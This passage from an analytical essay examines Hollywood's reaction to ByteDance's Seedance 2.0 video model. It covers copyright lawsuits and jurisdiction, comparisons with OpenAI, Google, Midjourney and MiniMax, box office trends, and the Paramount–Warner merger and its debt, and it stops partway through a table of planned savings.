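It is less clear whether this is a Chinese habit. *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026), a paper from the think tank Asia Society that otherwise raises concerns about Chinese video models, notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released their tools.

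The gap at launch also changed. In spring ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video-editing app CapCut, where it blocked uploaded images of real faces or copyrighted characters and put an invisible watermark on the output. The Batch could not establish whether the blocks also applied when people used the model through other companies. In October, SuperCLUE gave models zero points for tasks they could not complete because of content moderation, time limits or rules about real people. By then Seedance's safeguards were strict enough to hurt its score. Kuai Keji named both Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash among the models that lost points this way, but did not report how many points each lost.

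### How far the DeepSeek comparison goes

Ynet called Seedance a "DeepSeek moment", and Neely made the same comparison. In January 2025, DeepSeek startled American AI firms and their investors by releasing a language model that was close to the best American ones, had been trained cheaply, and could be downloaded by anyone. Seedance resembles that model in its quality and the surprise it caused. Ynet saw a contest "between Chinese prestige and American prestige", and the comparison with DeepSeek is fair as far as prestige is concerned.

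The comparison with DeepSeek is weak on the points that made DeepSeek disruptive. ByteDance did not release Seedance 2.0 for download, and it has not disclosed the model's size or training methods, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was cheap to develop. ByteDance is also a large, established company, with a workforce that The Ankler put at more than 110,000. Ynet's own article credits the breakthrough to Wu Yonghui, a scientist who came to ByteDance from Google DeepMind, where he worked on Gemini, which further complicates the idea of a contest between nations.

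DeepSeek frightened companies that sold competing models, while Seedance mostly frightened people who make films. A better American model would threaten them in the same way. Neely seems to have recognized this, because he called the release "another DeepSeek and Sora 2 moment", and Sora 2 came from OpenAI in California.

Axios supported the wider comparison with a figure from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many AI models. Chinese open-source models grew from almost none of the service's usage in mid-2024 to about a third by the end of 2025. The figure covers only OpenRouter traffic and models that anyone can download, so it is weak evidence about the prospects of a closed video generator.

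### What an American court can reach

The legal claim is the most serious, because if it were true, the studios' letters would be little more than requests. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* reported the copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz's version of it in February. He argued that ByteDance no longer had a known presence in the United States after the TikTok sale, so it could ignore a lawsuit. The resulting default judgment (a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond) would be worthless unless a court enforced it somewhere ByteDance has assets. He added that Chinese courts have been unwilling to enforce American copyright claims.

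The argument's weak point is its premise about ByteDance's presence in the United States. The company kept a stake in TikTok's American joint venture and full ownership of the app's advertising and e-commerce businesses there. Since the spring it has also offered Seedance to paying CapCut users in the country. A judge can't simply make an American subsidiary pay for what a research team in Beijing did, because the law treats parent and subsidiary as separate. But the parent owns its shares in American companies, and a studio that won a judgment against the parent could try to seize them.

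A court must first have power over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery have already tested this against a Chinese AI company with far less business in America than ByteDance. In September 2025, five months before the Cruise–Pitt clip, they sued MiniMax, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). The defendants, one in Shanghai and the other in Singapore, argued that an American court had no authority over them.

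Judge Blumenfeld rejected the argument in May 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he considered the defendants' contacts with the United States as a whole and found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough at this stage. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) reported that he also let the copyright claims about both training and output proceed. The ruling doesn't decide whether MiniMax infringed anything, and it doesn't help the studios collect money in Shanghai. The studios also said that MiniMax kept its service running after they sent it a letter of complaint, which is how Guadamuz would expect a Chinese company to behave, although MiniMax did appear in court to argue.

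On 2 October a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against ByteDance Inc., an American company in the ByteDance group, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The plaintiffs, YouTube creators led by Ted Entertainment, accuse the company of taking millions of YouTube videos to train its video models. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had got around some of YouTube's technical protections. The suit isn't about Disney's characters, but it shows that plaintiffs can sue a ByteDance company in California and that ByteDance defends itself there.

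A court order can also bind the American companies between ByteDance and its users. An injunction against ByteDance would apply to anyone who knew of it and actively helped the company break it. That could include Apple and Google if they kept offering a banned service in their app stores. It could also include a cloud provider that hosts the model, or a reseller such as Higgsfield.

Suing these intermediaries for damages is harder. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and other intermediaries will probably rely on that ruling. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal argue in their case against Midjourney that the ruling does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement. If they are right, Netflix's complaint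 about *Bridgerton* hashtags on ByteDance's official accounts could matter more than it seemed to in February.

American copyright law generally covers only what happens in the United States, so training that took place entirely in China would be hard to challenge there, and an American judge can do little about clips that people in China make for each other. The studios would have to take those claims to Chinese courts, which are less hostile to them than Guadamuz's remarks might suggest. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating infringing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Linklaters' *China* describes the judgment as the country's first of this kind. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, discuss it alongside judgments from courts in Zhejiang and Shanghai on the liability of AI platforms. A studio could sue under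 Chinese law without needing anyone to enforce an American judgment, though Guadamuz's point about minimal penalties would still apply.

ByteDance's behaviour suggests that it cares about the American market, which also weakens the fear that Chinese practice will become the default. It postponed the model's release abroad when the complaints arrived, according to heise online's *Copyright trouble*. In August it signed a copyright agreement with the MPA, as Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported. No court had ordered either step. A Chinese company that sold only at home, or gave its model away for download, would be much harder to influence.

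### The "reconnaissance strike"

The Ankler saw ByteDance's retreat as a tactic. It argued that the release looked "less like a product launch and more like a reconnaissance strike", in which an attacker tests its capabilities, observes the enemy's defences and withdraws. On this view, ByteDance's promise of better safeguards might signal escalation rather than surrender.

Almost any behaviour fits this theory, since ByteDance's concession can be read as preparation and a refusal to change anything would have looked aggressive. The theory does suggest that the company would return with a bolder product once it knew how Hollywood would react, but the CapCut version it released in spring had more restrictions than the one in the February test. Delaying the release abroad to gather information would also have hurt ByteDance, because Alibaba and Google used those months to catch up.

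The Ankler itself describes an "AI launch-outrage-retreat cycle" that Hollywood keeps repeating, and its author had earlier written about how the industry stifled Sora's rise. If American launches go through the same cycle, a simpler explanation is that shocking demonstrations are good publicity.

### Soft power

*Cinematic Sovereignty*, which Asia Society published on 18 February, makes the most ambitious version of the case, one that would still apply even if ByteDance obeyed every copyright law. Its author, a fellow at the society's Center for China Analysis, argues that Hollywood made American values and tastes seem normal around the world. This is soft power, a country's ability to influence others through the appeal of its culture. The author expects that influence to depend less on studios and more on the "default creative workflow stack", meaning the software that most creators use.

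According to the paper, China has lasting advantages in supplying that software. Its short-video apps produce enormous amounts of footage and user feedback. Kuaishou alone averaged 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, who spent over two hours a day on it. Cheap energy lowers the cost of running models. Many Chinese developers release models that anyone can download, while American companies often block users in certain countries. The paper also suggests that weak copyright enforcement in China may make more training data available. It concedes, however, that this doesn't show what any particular model was trained on, and that Google has all of YouTube.

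The point about downloads is weaker for video than for text. In Arena's ranking of 12 May, the top 27 models were all proprietary, and the best Chinese model with an open licence, from Tencent, was 29th. The creators the paper discusses would get the good Chinese models as they get the American ones, through an account that the company can close.

A larger problem is that using a Chinese tool does not make a film Chinese. A Hollywood film shot with German cameras does not spread German values. The clips that made Seedance famous outside China showed Batman fighting Catwoman, George Costanza fighting Jerry Seinfeld and a 15-second version of *The Lord of the Rings*. People were using a powerful new Chinese tool to make more Hollywood material. That may have cost the studios money, but it is evidence of American rather than Chinese cultural appeal.

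Unlike a camera maker, the owner of a hosted AI model can refuse a user's request. If ByteDance blocked scenes that displease the Chinese government, and the world's filmmakers depended on its tools, the developer's nationality would affect what they could make. This would be the best reply to the objection, but the paper doesn't mention censorship. Its argument is that cheap production lets billions of people tell their own stories, so American stories get a smaller share of the world's attention even if Hollywood's films are as good as ever.

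A filmmaker in Lagos or Jakarta could well take attention away from Hollywood with a local story made using ByteDance's model, but the same story made with Google's model would take away just as much. The developer's nationality would matter mainly where American companies refuse to sell or where a Chinese company has better distribution. ByteDance has that advantage in CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile, though Google has put its own model into YouTube Shorts.

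The paper's recommendations are milder than its title suggests. It recommends that Washington treat AI video as "soft power infrastructure", invest in creative tools and clarify licensing. It also rejects an arms race and proposes working with China on watermarks, copyright protection and even energy.

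## The case that ByteDance was an easy target

Hollywood had a very similar dispute with OpenAI, an American company, four months earlier. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, in September 2025, and lifelike copies of famous people and characters soon spread online. TheWrap argued in mid-February that the two uproars differed only in how fast the studios responded. Most studios had quietly pressed OpenAI to add safeguards, but the MPA publicly attacked ByteDance within two days, and Disney sent its letter the day after.

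TheWrap argued that ByteDance made "a far easier foil", and an unnamed person familiar with the studios' thinking called it "public enemy No. 1". ByteDance lacked the working relationships with media companies that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had, and its TikTok app competes with films and television for people's time. The studios were also about to negotiate with Hollywood's unions, with AI high on the agenda, so attacking ByteDance let them pose as defenders of actors and writers.

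ByteDance could be guilty of everything in the letters and still be an easy target. The easy-target claim is that the studios would have treated a business partner more gently. The test is how they treated other AI companies that they accused of copying their films.

### Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

The pressure on OpenAI was more public than TheWrap suggests. Sora 2 came out on 30 September, and at first studios had to opt out to keep their characters out of the tool. On 6 October Rivkin complained in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that infringing videos had "proliferated". He said it was OpenAI's job to prevent them, not the rights holders', and asked for "immediate and decisive action".

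Two big talent agencies also objected publicly. According to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*, CAA called control, permission and payment a fundamental right of the people whose work was at stake. Its rival WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out.

Rivkin thus took six days to criticise OpenAI. He took about five to respond to ByteDance, counting from the probable start of the limited test. For the MPA, at least, the response to ByteDance looks instant mostly because of the date from which it is counted.

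Rivkin's wording differed more. He told OpenAI to fix its service but told ByteDance to stop infringing at once. He called Seedance a "Chinese AI service" and did not mention that OpenAI was American. TheWrap's contrast is also more accurate for the individual studios, five of which wrote to ByteDance within a week.

The two companies' concessions also had different effects. OpenAI abandoned its opt-out policy within days, and TheWrap says the furor then died down. NPR (2025) reported that by 20 October the talent agencies, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI were all backing the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital copies of performers. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, but this did not stop the letters.

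OpenAI's promise was more specific than ByteDance's, which may partly explain the apparent unequal treatment. OpenAI had said it would give rights holders more control over the use of their characters. ByteDance gave no details of what it would change, and its spokesperson would not elaborate when TheWrap asked.

ByteDance and OpenAI may not have behaved quite the same way either. Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of Japan's House of Representatives, tried Sora 2 and got one popular anime character after another, but Mickey Mouse and Superman "did not appear", Comics Beat reported. (The site dates his blog post to 5 August, before Sora 2 existed, so he probably wrote it in October.) Seedance users were making videos of Spider-Man and Batman. If Shiozaki's result was typical, OpenAI was already protecting some of Disney's and Warner Bros.' most famous characters, and the two studios had more to complain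 about with Seedance in February than with Sora 2 in October.

Paramount is a better test, because Sora 2 did not protect everyone's characters. NPR described a Sora video of SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs, and Paramount's letter to ByteDance, sent three days after Robinson's post, also listed SpongeBob. If Paramount was one of the studios that dealt with OpenAI quietly, it treated the two companies differently over the same character, and weaker safeguards can't fully explain the difference.

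### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

Disney had its own reason to be friendly to OpenAI. On 11 December 2025 the companies announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney also said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, use its technology in Disney products and show some of the videos on Disney+. The licence covered characters such as Iron Man and Elsa, but not the actors who play or voice them.

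Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, explained the choice of OpenAI as a partner without mentioning nationality. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had agreed to "honor and value and respect" Disney's content by paying a licence fee and accepting guardrails, and that talks with Google had made no progress.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) says that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares. The fee therefore apparently involved no cash, and Disney would have gained if OpenAI did well. Android Authority described OpenAI's rights to the characters as exclusive, and those rights would be worth less if another tool produced Elsa for free.

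When Disney wrote to ByteDance in February, it was therefore defending both its copyrights and a future partner's product. This supports TheWrap's point about business ties, but Disney had the same motive to act against any competitor of OpenAI, including American ones.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its range of products, and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. BusinessDay reported that the companies had never completed the deal and that no money had changed hands. TheWrap's main example of a tie between OpenAI and Hollywood was therefore still only a plan when the studios attacked ByteDance. The plan could still have influenced their behaviour, since Disney had expected it to start in the spring.

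### Midjourney, MiniMax and Google

The first AI company the major studios sued was American. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed on 4 September, according to Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and Midjourney's *Joint Stipulation to Consolidate Cases* (2025). Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) identifies Midjourney as a Delaware corporation. The studios alleged that Midjourney had trained on their works and produced their characters even when users did not ask for them, such as returning Spider-Man for a request for a superhero fight scene. They also said they had sent Midjourney cease-and-desist letters before suing.

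Twelve days after Warner's complaint, the same three companies sued MiniMax of Shanghai, which Bloomberg Law described as worth about $3 billion. MiniMax marketed its Hailuo AI service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The accusations were much like those against Midjourney, but the studios also said MiniMax had used their characters in its advertising. Loeb & Loeb mentions posts on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and "paid partnerships" with Instagram users.

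Suing a company in China was slow. The studios had to formally deliver the complaint to the defendants, which specialists told them could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. On 19 December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed. On 12 February, the day Rivkin denounced Seedance, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeking service of complaint v. China-based MiniMax via Hague Convention* (2026) reported that the suit had "not gotten off the ground".

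A public letter takes a day or two, so the studios' experience with MiniMax may help explain why they chose letters and publicity for ByteDance. It would be only part of the explanation, because ByteDance has American subsidiaries.

Disney sent Google a letter too, on 10 December, a day before announcing the OpenAI deal, according to Gizmodo. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* quotes it as accusing Google of infringement on a "massive scale", a phrase Rivkin later used about ByteDance. The letter covered the video model Veo, the image tools Imagen and Nano Banana, and the distribution of infringing material through YouTube. Disney said it had been raising its concerns for months and that the infringement had only increased.

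David Singer of the law firm Jenner & Block sent Disney's letter to Google, and two months later he sent its letter to ByteDance. The same firm represents the studios against Midjourney and MiniMax. Disney had also sent letters to Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI, so its letter to ByteDance was part of an existing campaign against mostly American targets.

Google responded by taking down the dozens of videos that Disney had flagged. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist*, it mentioned a "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship with Disney". By February its Gemini chatbot was refusing to draw Elsa and some other characters, though WDWNT's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* found that the block was incomplete.

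The table puts the five disputes in order of the first public action.

| Company | Main accusation | First public action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney (US) | Training on studio works and generating characters | Lawsuit on 11 June 2025, about three years after the service opened | Still in court in autumn 2026 |
| MiniMax (China) | The same, plus advertising with the characters | Lawsuit on 16 September 2025, about a year after its video tool appeared | Judge let the claims proceed in May 2026 |
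| OpenAI (US) | Generating characters unless owners opted out | MPA statement on 6 October 2025, six days after launch | Disney licence in December; Sora and the licence ended in March 2026 |
| Google (US) | Training on Disney's works, generating characters and spreading the results | Disney letter on 10 December 2025, after months of private complaints | Videos removed; partial block on characters by February 2026 |
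| ByteDance (China) | Training on studio works and generating characters | MPA statement on 12 February 2026, about five days after testing began | Agreement with the MPA in August 2026 |

The studios sued the two small companies, Midjourney, which is American, and MiniMax, which is Chinese, and sent letters or statements to the three giants. They took much the same kind of action against ByteDance as Disney had taken against Google. If an easy target is one that can't afford a long court case, Midjourney and MiniMax were easier targets than ByteDance.

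The cases against them have also gone further. On 22 May, Judge Blumenfeld wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement by MiniMax, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

Midjourney, despite being American, faces unusually intrusive demands. Under an order of 29 September, it must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

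Midjourney asked the court to make the studios disclose their own use of AI, and sought a review when a judge refused in mid-June, The Art Newspaper (2026) reported. In July it asked for judgment on one of the studios' claims, that it contributed to its users' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on Midjourney's motion when PayAuthors described the September order.

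### Japan's objections to both models

If American business ties explain why Hollywood was gentler with OpenAI than with ByteDance, Japan should have treated the two companies more equally. Both are foreign there, and Disney's licence gave Japanese publishers no reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

The trade body CODA, whose members include Studio Ghibli, Bandai and Square Enix, sent OpenAI a written request on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Sora 2's launch. CODA (2025) said that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and that copying works to train the model might itself be infringement. It also rejected the opt-out system. As Amber V summarised CODA's argument, Japanese law in principle requires permission in advance, so a company can't escape liability by letting owners object afterwards.

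CODA mildly asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission and to respond "sincerely" to their complaints. Gizmodo remarked that CODA made no demands. Shiozaki was sterner. He objected that OpenAI protected American characters but not Japanese ones, and he suggested that the government use its powers of investigation under the AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025.

The official response to Seedance 2.0 came much faster. On 13 February, a day after the official launch, the minister Kimi Onoda said that the unlicensed use of copyrighted material "cannot be overlooked". Accounts of the government's next step vary in tone. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance's New AI Video Model*, reported that the government planned to establish the facts and seek improvements while working with ByteDance. Kwaak (2026), in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using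 copyrighted characters*, reported that the government had directed the company to act.

The anime association NAFCA also protested, and ByteDance began to block prompts that named famous heroes. Alves credits the Japanese protests in *ByteDance limits Seedance 2.0 after Japanese pressure*, but five Hollywood studios were pressing for the same thing, and his article does not show whose pressure ByteDance was responding to.

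Japan therefore complained about the American model as well as the Chinese one, and CODA's legal argument against OpenAI was as broad as any in the letters to ByteDance. Japan's faster response to ByteDance may simply reflect experience, since officials had dealt with Sora 2 only a few months before and knew what to look for. Politics may also have played a part, since Onoda is responsible for economic security as well as intellectual property, and a minister with that job might be quicker to confront a Chinese company. The Japanese reaction doesn't show how much each mattered.

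### Why ByteDance was easier to attack

The studios sued an American company first and have pursued it harder than they pursued ByteDance. This contradicts a simple version of the easy-target reading, that they picked on ByteDance because it was Chinese. ByteDance's nationality shows mainly in Rivkin's language.

Business ties better explain why the studios went public so quickly against ByteDance. Disney complained to Google in private for months before it sent a letter, and most studios also kept their complaints to OpenAI private, at least at first. Nobody has reported similar private talks with ByteDance, and Hollywood's first known complaint against it was a press statement. A studio that publicly insults a partner risks losing business, and ByteDance had little to offer that the studios would miss.

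The rest of TheWrap's argument is less convincing. TheWrap says TikTok competes with films and television for people's time, but so does YouTube, and Google still got months of private warnings. TheWrap also says ByteDance lacked connections in Hollywood, but it had one to Paramount, which was still the second studio to send a letter. Paramount is run by David Ellison, whose father co-founded Oracle, one of the investors in TikTok's American business.

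The coming union negotiations gave the studios a good reason to take a public stand in February 2026, whoever the offender was. They help explain why Paramount, Netflix and Sony, which had joined neither the Midjourney nor the MiniMax lawsuit, now wrote their own letters. TheWrap's unnamed source also said that performers had "made a lot of progress" in getting the studios to react more forcefully. If so, an American company that released a similar tool that month might have had much the same reception.

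The effect of ByteDance's weaker safeguards is harder to separate from that of its lack of ties to Hollywood. Its test version let users generate characters that Sora 2 apparently refused, and a company that wanted Hollywood's business would have had more reason to block them. The studios may have been harsher because the offence was worse, because they had nothing to lose, or both. A clean test would need an American company with no ties to Hollywood that had launched an equally capable video model with equally weak safeguards in the same month. None of the other four companies fits that description.

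## The case that Hollywood's main troubles lay elsewhere

Los Angeles had been losing film and television jobs for about three years when Robinson posted the Cruise–Pitt clip. By December 2026 the local entertainment industry had lost an estimated 57,000 jobs in four years, and more than 80 related businesses had closed, according to Los Angeles Times figures cited by the local news site MyNewsLA in *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026). Production had fallen after the pandemic and the 2023 strikes, in which AI was one of the issues in dispute. The wildfires followed in January 2025. Within days, a WhatsApp group of industry workers had drafted a petition to keep production in the city, and it later collected more than 20,000 signatures, according to *How Hollywood Stopped Making Movies in Hollywood* (Parris, 2026).

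The clip also appeared while Netflix and Paramount were both trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, in February 2026. All three companies wrote to ByteDance between the 14th and the 17th of that month. Many people at Warner did not know who would employ them by the end of the year. When Reese wrote that it was "likely over for us", his readers already had reasons unrelated to Seedance to believe him.

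Some commentators think Hollywood's other troubles matter more than the clip. Hugh Linehan of the Irish Times expressed a version of this view in the headline of his August column, *Of course Hollywood is dying. It's been dying for nearly 80 years* (2026). News reports, such as Al Jazeera's in April, often mentioned two older troubles, weak cinema revenue and the Paramount merger, alongside the clip.

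### Cinema revenue since 2019

Annual box office revenue in the United States and Canada regularly passed $11 billion before the pandemic but has not come close since, according to the Associated Press report *Warner/Paramount sets up Hollywood to shrink from Big 5 to Big 4* (Bahr, 2026).

| Year | Domestic box office | Approximate value in 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over $11 billion | Over $11 billion |
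| 2023 | $8.91 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 2024 | Below the 2023 figure | Below $7.3 billion |
| 2025 | $8.87 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 2026, to 15 November | $8.76 billion | Below $7.0 billion |

The revenue figures from 2023 onwards come from Inquisitr's *North American theaters reach $8.76 billion, 20% ahead of 2025* (2026), which summarises reports in Variety and other outlets. It describes 2023 as the best year since the pandemic, so 2024 must have been lower. When Bahr wrote that one year since 2020 had exceeded $9 billion, she probably meant 2023, by a slightly different count. The last column adjusts for general consumer prices, which were about 19% higher than in 2019 in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. After this adjustment, cinemas would have had to take in about $14 billion in 2025 to match 2019.

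The first quarter of 2026 brought in $1.77 billion, the best first quarter since the pandemic but 27% below that of 2019, which implies a 2019 figure of about $2.4 billion. A journalist writing in April could describe that as either a recovery or a slump.

By mid-November the choice was harder to justify, because the gap with 2019 had shrunk to 9%. Cinemas must have taken about $9.6 billion by the same point in 2019. Without the first quarter of each year, the gap was only about 3%. Inquisitr reported that takings for the whole of 2026 would probably exceed $10 billion for the first time since 2019.

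Most of the improvement came in the summer. Domestic cinemas took $4.61 billion from May to August, 26.1% more than in 2025 (Coyle, 2026, *Here's how the summer box office blew up*). Only the summer of 2013 brought in more, not adjusting for inflation.

Attendance recovered much less than revenue. Coyle quoted S&P Global figures that put ticket sales by mid-August at 547.1 million in 2026, down 31% from 795.9 million in 2019. Higher prices, especially for large screens such as IMAX, made up most of the difference. If revenue was down about 9%, the average ticket cost roughly a third more than in 2019. This is only an estimate, because the two percentages cover slightly different parts of the year.

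People who call the box office weak are usually comparing it with 2019, and they are right, especially about attendance. In *Is Hollywood back?* (The Week, 6 August), Mathis (2026) described blockbusters reviving a business that the pandemic and strikes had slowed. Mathis is also right, but is comparing the box office with the years since 2020.

Five days later, the Irish Times made the bolder claim, beneath Linehan's headline, that box office revenues were "at record levels", without naming a country or a period. In the United States and Canada, this was nearly true of the summer, which ended second to 2013 without adjusting for inflation. It was not true of the year, since even the $10 billion that analysts expected would fall well short of 2019. The claim fits some parts of the business better, such as IMAX, which had its best month ever in July.

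Neither the decline nor the recovery has much to do with ByteDance. Revenue collapsed years before Seedance existed, and it rose by 20% in the year the Cruise–Pitt clip was said to have shaken Hollywood. Seedance users copied Spider-Man, among other characters, in February, and by mid-November Sony's new Spider-Man film had earned $2.5 billion worldwide. The free clips did not satisfy the demand for Spider-Man, though the studios could still object to unlicensed copies that cost them no ticket sales.

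Reese had warned of a lone filmmaker with Christopher Nolan's talent and a computer. Nolan's film *The Odyssey* grossed $1.8 billion, and many people made a special effort to see it on 70 mm film.

Higher revenue does not necessarily bring back jobs, however. Two of the year's most surprising hits were horror films by young directors who had started on YouTube. Curry Barker's *Obsession* cost less than $1 million and earned more than $500 million worldwide, and Kane Parsons' *Backrooms* earned $394.1 million on a budget of $10 million. Both films made a lot of money for their distributors and for cinemas, but a budget of under $1 million pays for very little work by set builders and camera crews.

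### How Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery

David Ellison's company Skydance bought Paramount for $8 billion in 2025 and then set out to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, a much larger company. In December 2025, Warner instead agreed to sell Netflix its film studio, its library and HBO, but not its cable channels. Paramount responded with a hostile bid, bypassing Warner's managers and appealing directly to its shareholders. It wanted all of Warner, including the news channel CNN.

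Netflix and Paramount argued for most of the winter about whose offer for Warner was better. Netflix's was worth $27.75 a share. When Paramount raised its offer to $31 in late February, Netflix declined to match it and withdrew on the 26th, two weeks after Rivkin's statement about Seedance. Netflix's chief executives said Warner had always been a "nice to have". Warner owed Netflix a $2.8 billion termination fee, and Paramount borrowed money to help pay it, according to *Hollywood Is Blaming AI for Its Job Losses. Merger Paperwork Says Otherwise* (Thoelcke, 2026), an article on an investment site.

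Paramount and Warner signed their agreement before the end of the month. The price was $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, which is why reports give such different figures.

On 13 April, more than a thousand actors, writers, directors and other film workers, including Denis Villeneuve, Kristen Stewart and Joaquin Phoenix, published an open letter against the merger. They warned of "fewer jobs across the production ecosystem", higher costs and less choice for audiences, and pointed out that only four major American studios would remain. In the passages quoted in *'Unequivocal opposition'* (Coyle, 2026), they blame consolidation and do not mention AI. Damon Lindelof, the co-creator of *Lost*, signed although he was under contract to Warner. He expected one of the two studio lots to become a "Ghost Town" once a single company owned both.

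Paramount answered that the merger would give creators "more avenues for their work, not fewer". The merger's famous supporters included the director James Cameron. Two months after his digital double became the main evidence people cited that Hollywood had no future, Tom Cruise narrated a short film about Paramount for CinemaCon, the cinema owners' convention. He ended it on top of the studio's water tower, saying that the future looked "pretty great from here".

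Cinema owners worried that the merger would reduce the supply of films. Michael O'Leary, president of their trade body, Cinema United, said that mergers between studios had historically led to fewer films. Ellison promised more, with at least 30 releases a year. Cinema United also warned that the merged company could control as much as 40% of the domestic box office. Both studios would have to do much better to reach that share than they did in 2025, when Warner's films took 21% and Paramount's took 6%, a total of 27%.

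Warner's shareholders approved the sale in April, and in June the Justice Department said it would not intervene. A group of states sued anyway. *Hollywood Reacts to the Paramount Merger Settlement* (Bryant, 2026) reported on 21 September that Paramount had settled with 12 state attorneys general, which removed the last obstacle to the sale.

Under the settlement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the company must make at least 30 films a year for five years and keep both studio lots in Los Angeles. According to Thoelcke, it must also do 20% of its film production in the United States for the first two years and more than 30% for the next three, and there is a fund for workers who lose their jobs in the merger. The Writers Guild dropped its own lawsuit in return for $17.5 million for its health fund and a five-year ban on laying off writers at CBS News. The guild still said the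 deal would damage writers and the industry.

Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, reported that the takeover closed on 6 October. Warner's shareholders received slightly more than $31 a share in cash, according to Parlevliet (2026), in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes*. The combined company is now called Skydance, and Ellison runs it with a co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz. It owns CBS, CNN and HBO as well as the two film studios. Fuster (2026), in *The Skydance Film Enigma*, wrote that it plans to release 30 films a year, rising to 32 in the third year, which would be more than any single company had ever released in a year.

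### Gulf money and a shared stake in TikTok

The merger gave foreign investors a large share of one of Hollywood's biggest companies. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates helped pay for it, and Paramount expected their funds to hold nearly 50% of the company's equity indirectly, without voting rights. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasters, allowed foreign ownership of up to 100% in case of later investments. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the decision alarming. She and other critics argued that so much money could buy influence behind the scenes even without votes. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund would part-own major American news outlets.

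ByteDance, by comparison, has no reported stake in Skydance. A large stake in the owner of CNN and Warner Bros. gives foreign governments a more direct way to shape what Americans watch than a video generator does, though the lack of votes limits that influence. American politicians who worry about China do so because they see it as a rival, so they can consistently accept Saudi money and reject Chinese software. But they can't easily describe the dispute as a foreign company attacking an American industry when foreign governments own so much of one of the main complainants.

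A second complication is that the Ellison family has ties to TikTok. David Ellison runs a studio that accused ByteDance of copying its films, while Oracle, which his father, Larry, co-founded, is ByteDance's partner in TikTok's American joint venture.

This connection is easy to exaggerate. Oracle has many other shareholders, and its stake in TikTok does not belong to Skydance. The family tie also did not stop Paramount from writing to ByteDance before Warner and Netflix did. Still, the link shows how closely the two sides of the supposed national conflict do business together. The Emirati fund MGX is another investor in the TikTok venture, and the Emirates helped finance Skydance's purchase of Warner, though not necessarily through the same fund.

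### Six billion dollars of savings

Skydance ended up with nearly $87 billion of debt. By 2 December its share price had fallen more than 30% since the merger closed, leaving the company with a market value of $32.4 billion, according to *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs*, an article on the animation news site Cartoon Brew (Lang, 2026).

To pay down the debt, Skydance plans to save at least $6 billion a year within three years, with about 30% of that, or $1.8 billion, in the first year. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, listed where the money is supposed to come from:

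| Area | Planned annual savings | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Merging departments, removing duplicate jobs, using less office space, AI for administrative work |
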